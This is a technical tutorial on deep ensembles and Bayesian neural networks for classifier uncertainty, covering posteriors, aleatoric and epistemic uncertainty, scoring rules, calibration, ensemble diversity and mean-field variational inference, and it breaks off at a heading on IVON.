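# Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks for predictive uncertainty in classification

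## Predicted probabilities, posteriors and measures of uncertainty

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are methods for estimating how far to trust a neural network's predictions. Both are widely used for classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and assign a probability to each class on a fixed list. An ordinary classifier computes these probabilities from a single setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that started training from different random weights. A Bayesian neural network averages the probabilities over many settings of the weights, drawn from a distribution that describes how plausible each setting is given the training data.

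Predictions are averaged because a single network is often overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two classifiers on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. A 5-layer LeNet, an older design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, a more recent design, was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This gap matters when someone acts on the probability. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, which it can't do reliably if the detector's confidence is inflated.

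### From an input to class probabilities

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number for each of the K classes. These numbers, the logits, can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here x is the input, w the weights and z_k the logit for class k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

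Training searches for weights that make the correct labels of the training data D probable. The product of the probabilities that the network gives to those labels is the likelihood, p(D|w). Software minimises its negative logarithm, usually with a penalty on large weights that practitioners call weight decay:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

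This loss has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². That is the prior, p(w). Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The log posterior is the sum of the log likelihood and the log prior, minus log p(D). The log likelihood is the negative of the sum in the loss, the Gaussian prior contributes −‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and p(D) does not depend on w. The log posterior is therefore −L(w) plus a constant, provided that λ = 1/σ². (If the software averages the loss over the N examples instead of summing it, λ = 1/(Nσ²).) Minimising the loss with weight decay is thus equivalent to maximising the posterior density, and stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower prior.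 Training can stop at any one of many peaks, so "MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution" here means a local maximum of the posterior, not necessarily the highest one. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the same derivation for regularisers in general. They add that the Gaussian prior is popular because it is mathematically convenient, and that no theoretical argument makes it better than the alternatives.

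### Averaging over the posterior

A MAP solution keeps one point of the posterior and throws the rest away. Other settings of the weights may fit the training data about as well and still give different probabilities for a new input. The Bayesian answer is to use all of them, each in proportion to its posterior density:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This average is the posterior predictive, also called the Bayesian model average.

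For a neural network, the integral has no closed form. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is also Gaussian and has an exact formula. In a network, the weights pass through nonlinear layers and a softmax, so the product of likelihood and prior has no standard form. Even its normalising constant, p(D), is an integral over all possible weights that nobody can solve exactly. Approximating the integral on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a network with only 100 weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) describe the integrals of interest as covering millions of dimensions and a posterior with many peaks.

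What remains is Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an average over a distribution by averaging over random draws from it. A Bayesian neural network in practice takes S draws from a distribution q(w) that approximates the posterior. A deep ensemble takes M trained solutions. Side by side:

$$\text{Bayesian network: } \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s),\quad w_s \sim q(w) \qquad\qquad \text{Ensemble: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

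Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks both average softmax probabilities with equal shares, rather than averaging the network weights. They differ in where those weights come from. If q were the exact posterior, the Bayesian average over S draws would approach the posterior predictive as S grew, with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√S for independent draws. If q is a poor approximation, more draws only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Each of the M members of an ensemble is the end point of an optimisation, near a peak, rather than a draw from a stated distribution over weights. It counts for 1/M regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it.

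Both averages are older than deep learning. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used cross-validation to tune a classifier's architecture and then showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the remaining error. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should come from integrating over the posterior. His simple approximation to the integral "moderated" the outputs of the most probable network, making them less extreme, and improved performance. In the same year, MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, built on his earlier work with hybrid Monte Carlo, now better known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates draws from the posterior instead of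 fitting a simple distribution to it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) brought the two lines of work together in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, published at a conference in 2017. They offered ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative and compared them with approximate Bayesian neural networks on the quality of their uncertainty estimates, whereas earlier work on ensembles had mostly pursued accuracy.

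### Noisy labels and doubt about the model

A probability of 0.5 can reflect randomness in the outcome, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which is epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Further study would not help predict the toss. A person who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary.

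For a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty arises when the same kind of input carries different labels, such as a blurred digit that some annotators read as a 1 and others as a 7. A single network can represent this uncertainty. If annotators split 70 to 30, the best softmax output is 0.7 and 0.3. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data do not fully determine the weights. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, point out that a MAP fit does not capture epistemic uncertainty, and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. They also find that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that averaging over weights helps most where data are scarce or inputs unfamiliar.

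Researchers usually separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when the probability is spread evenly across the classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the individual networks' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks both output (0.5, 0.5), while another two output (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so both have a total entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Each network in the first pair also has an entropy of 0.69, so the epistemic part is zero. Each network in the second pair has an entropy of only 0.20, so the epistemic part is 0.49.

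Researchers disagree about how to interpret this split. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as whatever more information would remove, but concede that "reducible" is a vague word, because a new feature can separate two classes that overlapped before and so remove uncertainty that had looked like pure chance. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the entropy difference is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the epistemic term never falls, however much data arrive from the distribution the model will face, although a single observation acquired another way removes it entirely. Whether epistemic uncertainty counts as high or low can also depend on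 the definition. The conflicting pair above is close to maximally uncertain if the term means disagreement, but close to minimally uncertain if it means the number of models that remain plausible, since only two are left. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) works through an example of the same form. It seems safest to read the epistemic term as a measure of how much the networks in the average disagree, which is zero when they all make the same mistake.

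### Scoring predicted probabilities

Test data label a photograph as a cat but don't give the true probability that it shows one. Every measure of the quality of predicted probabilities therefore has to compare them with labels over many examples.

The most common measure is the test log-likelihood, the average over the test set of the log probability given to the true class. Higher is better and zero is perfect. A probability of 0.9 on the true class contributes −0.11, a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. Papers report the same quantity as LPPD or ELPD, or with the sign reversed as NLL, the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. The Brier score is gentler. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, averaged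 over the test set:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbf{1}[y=k] - p(y=k \mid x)\right)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the penalty for even a very bad prediction is bounded. Some papers omit the factor 1/K, and their scores are therefore larger by a factor of K, the number of classes.

Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution Q can never expect a better score by announcing some other distribution P, and strictly proper if every other P has a worse expected score. Suppose that a class is correct 70% of the time for inputs of a certain kind. Under the log score, announcing 0.7 earns 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.61 on average. Announcing 0.9 earns −0.76 and announcing 0.5 earns −0.69. Now replace the log score with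 one that simply pays out the probability on the outcome that occurs. The expected payment for announcing r is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which keeps rising until r = 1, so this improper rule rewards exaggeration. (Gneiting and Raftery orient their scores so that higher is better. Most newer work reverses the sign, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).)

Networks can end up overconfident even though the usual training loss is a proper score. A proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities give the best expected score under the true distribution, and training uses a finite sample. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the network overfit the NLL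 and its predicted probabilities on the same test data got worse.

Calibration isolates that second failing. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates the departure from this ideal. It sorts n test predictions into bins B_1, …, B_J by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

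$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, grouped into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 predictions with average confidence 0.95, and 51 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with average confidence 0.65, and 28 are correct, so its accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Without bins, the gap between overall confidence (0.83) and overall accuracy (0.79) would be 0.04, because underconfidence in the second group would offset part of the overconfidence in the first. Such errors can also cancel within a bin, so the ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

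A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a program that ignores its input and always outputs 0.1 for every class has confidence 0.1 and accuracy 0.1, so its ECE is zero. Weather forecasters have long known this problem from the climatological forecast, which repeats the historical frequencies for the date. Gneiting and Raftery note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, the concentration of probability on few outcomes. A proper score reveals the problem, since the program's test log-likelihood is log 0.1 = −2.3, far below that of any competent classifier. Calibration can also change while accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen to maximise the likelihood on held-out data. It often lowers the ECE a great deal, but, as *Revisiting the Calibration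 of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, it leaves every predicted class unchanged because the largest logit remains the largest. A comparison of methods by ECE should therefore also report accuracy or log-likelihood, and ideally include a temperature-scaled single network.

Inputs from outside the training classes need a different measure, because none of the available labels is correct for them. In out-of-distribution detection, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, give each an uncertainty score such as the entropy of its averaged prediction, and check whether the unfamiliar ones score higher. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the result over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar inputs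 score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can reach 1 even if its confidence is far too high on every input.

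## How a deep ensemble is trained and averaged

To train a deep ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues initialize M copies of one network with different random weights and train each copy in the ordinary way on the full training set. They recommend M = 5 by default. The copies do not interact, so separate machines can train them in parallel. To classify a new input, the user runs it through all M networks and averages their class probabilities.

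### Training the members

Each member minimises a proper scoring rule, normally the negative log-likelihood used for ordinary classifiers. Members differ in their initial weights and in the order they receive the training examples. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch, so a different order leads to different adjustments. Networks that start from different weights usually end at different minima of the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that these two sources of randomness were enough for good results.

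Their algorithm has an optional extra, adversarial training. For each training example x with label y, the software computes how the loss ℓ changes with each input value, and then shifts every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(w, x, y)\right)$$

Training then minimises the sum of the member's losses on x and x′. The default ε is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 for pixels that run from 0 to 255. This step is meant to keep the predicted probabilities from changing abruptly near a training example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training on both inputs improved results at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the effect faded as the ensemble grew. Later descriptions of deep ensembles generally leave this step out.

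Every member sees all the data, which departs from older practice. Ensembles of decision trees often rely on bagging, which trains each tree on a bootstrap sample: N random draws, with replacement, from the N training examples. One draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.368$$

A bootstrap sample therefore holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training photographs in 10 classes, each member would train on about 31,600 of them. Bagging is useful when a learning method would otherwise return the same model every time. Neural networks vary without it and usually improve with more data, and bagging made the ensembles worse in the 2017 experiments. In the regression simulations of *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep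 Ensembles* (2022), a naive bootstrap also had larger errors than an ordinary deep ensemble on all eight datasets.

The missing 37% is still the usual explanation, repeated in the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), but it is probably incomplete. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler baselines. Bootstrapping may still be useful in other settings. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) shows that, in a linear model, an ensemble that combines bootstrapping with random prior functions can reproduce the exact posterior. Without bootstrapping, there is an error whose lower bound depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

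### Averaging the predictions

Suppose three members classify an input whose true class is class 1. The log loss is the NLL for this one input. Losses and entropies are computed with natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Log loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.394 |
| Member B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.898 |
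| Member C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.897 | 0.613 |
| Mean of the three members | | | | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.55 | 0.383 | 0.067 | 0.598 | 0.877 |

The ensemble predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.55. Its loss of 0.598 is well below the mean member loss of 0.838, mainly because member C's confident mistake adds much less to the loss after averaging.

The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.877 and the mean entropy of the members is 0.635. The difference, 0.242, is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member to the ensemble, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. That divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here it is 0.327 for member A, 0.019 for member B and 0.379 for member C, so nearly all of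 the disagreement is between A and C.

Another option is to average the logits and then apply the softmax. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one, and in the example it gives (0.597, 0.316, 0.087). Some theorists prefer this method, but averaging the probabilities is more common.

### What the average guarantees

The ensemble's log loss is never worse than the mean log loss of its members. Write p_m for the probability that member m gives to the true class and p̄ for the average of these probabilities. The logarithm is a concave function, so its graph never rises above its tangent line. Taking the tangent at p̄ gives, for every member,

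$$\log p_m \le \log \bar{p} + \frac{p_m - \bar{p}}{\bar{p}}$$

Now average both sides over the members. The last term vanishes, because the deviations p_m − p̄ sum to zero. Reversing the signs leaves

$$-\log \bar{p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_m$$

This is Jensen's inequality for the convex function −log. It holds for every input and so for the average over any test set. The two sides are equal only if all members give the true class the same probability. The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap, which researchers often use to measure predictive diversity, meaning how much the members' predictions differ.

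In the example, the Jensen gap is 0.838 − 0.598 = 0.240, which is close to the entropy difference of 0.242 only by coincidence. The Jensen gap depends on the label, and would have been 0.515 if class 2 had been correct and 0.057 if class 3 had been. The entropy difference doesn't depend on the label, so it can be computed for new inputs. With the Brier score, the ensemble's improvement over its mean member exactly equals a measure of disagreement that doesn't depend on the label, the variance of the members' probabilities around their average. In the example, the mean member scores 0.182 and the ensemble 0.118, and the gap of 0.064 would be the same for any true class.

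Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the average of its members' losses, so a single member can still do better. Member A alone has a loss of 0.105, far below the ensemble's. But nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input, and over a whole test set the ensemble often beats every member. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) saw this with 100 networks they trained to predict phases of El Niño.

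Accuracy has no such guarantee either, because classification error is not a convex loss. For example, in a problem with two classes, three members might give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average of all three is 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong, even though its log loss is lower than the members' mean. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that with a convex loss and interchangeable members, the expected loss never rises when another member is added. They also show that, as the ensemble grows, classification error eventually falls on inputs where a very large ensemble would be right and rises on inputs where it would be wrong. When they averaged predictions made under random dropout by a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign growths, the log loss fell steadily as they averaged more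 predictions, while overall accuracy followed no clear trend.

An ensemble with a lower log loss can still be miscalibrated. If every member assigns probability 0.99 to the same wrong class, so does their average. Averaging members that are each well calibrated can also produce an underconfident ensemble.

### The experiments of 2017

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran their largest experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, using an Inception network, a strong image classifier of the time. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the class with the highest predicted probability is wrong.

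| Members | Top-1 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Adding the second member produced more than half of the total drop in NLL, while doubling the ensemble from five to ten lowered it by only another 0.020. McAfee and Barnes used much larger ensembles and found that the gains levelled off similarly, at roughly 10 to 20 members. A default of five captures most of the gain on ImageNet, but the best number depends on the task.

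The ImageNet test left out Bayesian methods for computational reasons. On MNIST and SVHN, the ensembles were compared with a Bayesian method, MC dropout, which switches off random units of a single trained network at prediction time and averages the results. All the networks had three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and were convolutional on SVHN. When both methods averaged the same number of predictions, the ensembles had lower classification error, NLL and Brier score on both datasets. But they required M training runs, while MC dropout required one.

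The next experiment used inputs from classes that the networks had never seen. Networks trained on MNIST digits were given letters from NotMNIST, and networks trained on SVHN were given CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. A good model should spread its probability widely over the known classes in such cases. As M grew, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the unfamiliar images rose much faster than that of MC dropout, which still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble had a weakness too, since its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

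A further test mixed digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. MC dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds because it misclassified letters with high confidence. The ensembles were much more reliable.

These results are good evidence that ensembles beat MC dropout on small image problems, but weaker evidence about Bayesian neural networks in general, because MC dropout was the only Bayesian approximation tested on classification. An ensemble of five also has five times as many parameters as the single network it was compared with. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that one larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold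 standard, but notes that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

### Where the members' differences come from

Averaging would change nothing if all members made the same predictions. Fredsgaard and Schmidt attribute the diversity among members mainly to the random initial weights and less to the random batches. A deep ensemble therefore shows how much predictions depend on chance in training, but not directly how much they would change with a different training set.

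Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both effects. They gave the training examples random weights, which imitates drawing a new dataset without removing any example, and trained a separate ensemble on each reweighted version. This let them split the total disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the batch order. On average, the part due to the data was 0.21 times as large as the part due to the seed on CIFAR-10, 0.42 times on news articles, 0.50 times on ImageNet and 0.55 times on a set of only 900 skin images. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced 83% to 94% of the part due to the seed. On these four tasks, ensembles therefore capture the larger share of the disagreement but not all of it. Jain and Bates also argue that the total disagreement approximates the Bayesian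 epistemic uncertainty. Their proof assumes a correctly specified model with identifiable parameters, which they concede is doubtful for deep networks. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats the dependence on random initialisation as a limitation that reprocessing an ensemble's outputs cannot remove.

Training from different random starts does not always make ensemble members disagree in useful ways. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that classify items such as molecules or linked documents by passing information along the connections of a graph. In classification, an ensemble of five gave the true labels less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did, compared with about 20% in classic computer vision benchmarks. The Jensen gap was close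 to zero, and the best single network sometimes matched the ensemble. The members had found different weights that compute nearly the same function. Averaging their weights into one network generally made predictions worse, which indicates that the weights did differ.

Vieira and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. Passing information between neighbours makes their predictions similar, while training fits the predictions to the labels at the labelled points. Members that fit the same labels and vary little from neighbour to neighbour cannot differ much, and the paper proves a bound on their disagreement from these two conditions. The explanation is partial because the bound covers only predictions for individual nodes of a graph and does not account for the dynamics of training.

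### Why forcing more diversity can backfire

Rearranging the Jensen gap suggests an obvious improvement:

$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{mean member loss} - \text{Jensen gap}$$

More diversity lowers an ensemble's loss if the members perform as well individually as before, but usually they do not. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with extra terms in the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and produced no statistically significant change in another 29%. For an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% under a moderate reward and to 70.2% under a strong one. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the ensembles of large networks as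 good as before or better.

Rewarding diversity can hurt an ensemble of large networks because most of their predictions are already correct and confident, and members can disagree about such an input only if at least one of them gets worse. Suppose three members all give the true class a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.020. If the reward pushes one of them down to 0.68, the average drops to 0.88 and the loss rises to 0.128. Disagreement is useful on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but the reward cannot be restricted to those inputs in advance. In the experiments, a standard ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward created strong disagreement. Small networks are more often uncertain or wrong, so they have more to gain from the reward.

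Mixing different architectures can add diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 such ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. Mixed ensembles did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles with members of equal quality. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little. Among random forests, by contrast, the most diverse one performed best. *LoMETab* (2026) reports that the accuracy of neural ensembles on tabular data also broadly rose with diversity, although not in every setting.

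Training all the members jointly on the ensemble's own loss does worse than training them independently, even though that loss is what the user cares about. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, and independent training did better in all eight combinations of architecture and ensemble size they tested. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Three DenseNets reached 70.6% and 60.8%, respectively.

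The reason is that the joint loss constrains only the average. Suppose two networks both correctly predict 10. If one moves to 4 and the other to 16, their average is still 10 and the joint loss does not change, but the individual errors and the measured diversity have grown by the same amount. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. They tested for it on four regression datasets by subtracting from each member its constant offset from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. This typically removed around half of the apparent diversity in jointly trained ensembles. Removing a few members at random also made those ensembles' predictions much worse, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled. On the CIFAR image benchmarks, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss, so the cancellation learned on training data does not carry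 over well to new inputs.

Coordinating only the members' training settings works better. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained the members' weights independently but chose the settings that worked best for the whole ensemble. These can differ from the best settings for a single network, because an ensemble can tolerate some overfitting by its members if their errors differ. Across image, graph, tabular and text classification, joint tuning generally matched or improved on individual tuning. The benefits were clearest for early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving, and for temperature scaling. Tuning weight decay jointly had more mixed effects, mostly on calibration, and it requires training a full ensemble for each candidate value. All joint tuning also requires some held-out examples that no member has trained on, which leaves less data for training. Fredsgaard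 and Schmidt propose a compromise in which the members' held-out sets overlap only partly, so that several members can score each held-out example while others train on it.

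## Approximate posteriors built around one solution

A deep ensemble gets its networks from separate training runs. The usual Bayesian methods fit a distribution q(w) during or after a single run, and the user can then sample any number of networks from it. Jospin and colleagues therefore treat Bayesian neural networks as a special case of ensemble learning, although the main purpose of these networks is to measure uncertainty, and any gain in accuracy is secondary. The methods below differ in how they fit q and in what they leave out of it.

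### How uncertain weights lower confidence

A two-class classifier needs only one logit z, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into the probability of class 1. With a single setting of the weights, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If the logit instead varies across draws from q, following a Gaussian distribution with mean m = 2 and standard deviation s = 2, a draw one standard deviation above the mean gives 0.98 and one standard deviation below gives 0.50. The low draw lowers the probability more than the high draw raises it because the sigmoid curve flattens as it approaches 1.

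The average over the whole Gaussian has no closed form. A common approximation swaps the sigmoid for the cumulative Gaussian curve, which has nearly the same shape and does have an exact average:

$$\int \text{sigmoid}(z)\, \mathcal{N}(z; m, s^2)\, dz \;\approx\; \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{2}{1.60}\right) = 0.78$$

This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every input. If the draws nearly agree on an input, with s = 0.5, its logit is divided by only 1.05 and its confidence is still 0.87. The approximation never changes the sign of the logit, so with two classes it doesn't change the predicted class. Any benefit depends on q producing a large s for the inputs whose confidence should be reduced.

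### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p). The posterior contains the unknown constant p(D), but Bayes' rule separates it from the rest:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\bigr) = \log p(D) - \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

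The expression in the large brackets is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(D), the log evidence. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO is higher when draws from q fit the training labels better, and the second term lowers the ELBO when q moves far from the prior.

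The mean-field version treats all the weights as independent and gives each its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. This doubles the number of values to train. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, the penalty for one weight is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The μ² term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithm grows without limit as σ shrinks, so q cannot collapse to a single point. A weight's distribution stays wide if the weight hardly affects the training loss and becomes narrow if the data constrain it tightly.

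To train such a network, software needs the gradient of an average over q, and q itself changes during training. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, solved this with a reparameterised gradient. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise value ε for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the gradient of the cost with respect to w by ordinary backpropagation.
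4. Pass that gradient on to μ unchanged and to σ after multiplying it by ε, add the direct contributions of the penalty, and update both.

Suppose a weight has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and the draw is ε = −1.2. The network then runs with w = 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.2) = 0.38. If the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −3, a larger weight would lower the loss. The gradient for μ is also −3, so μ rises. The gradient for σ is −3 × −1.2 = 3.6, so σ shrinks, because the noise moved the weight in the direction that raises the loss. At prediction time, each draw only requires sampling ε and running the network with the resulting weight.

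Mean-field inference leaves out correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. The best independent fit gives each a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, because wider distributions would produce more pairs of weights that don't compensate for each other. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, give this as the reason mean-field methods underestimate uncertainty. Their software adds a low-rank term to the covariance to restore some correlations.

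An approximation q fitted by minimizing KL(q‖p) usually leaves out the other modes as well. KL(q‖p) averages log(q/p) over draws from q, and this logarithm becomes very large where q has mass but the posterior p has almost none. If q has no mass in a region where the posterior does, no draws come from that region, so the omission barely changes the average. The survey *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024) links this asymmetry to underestimated uncertainty.

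A one-weight example shows the size of the effect. The posterior has two equal Gaussian peaks, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A q that matches one peak exactly has a divergence of log 2 = 0.69. A single Gaussian with the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of about 3.7, because it covers both peaks but also the region between them, where the posterior is close to zero. With ten equal, well-separated peaks, matching just one would give a divergence of log 10 = 2.3, even though q would leave out 90% of the posterior.

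### IVON: variational inference at the cost of ordinary training

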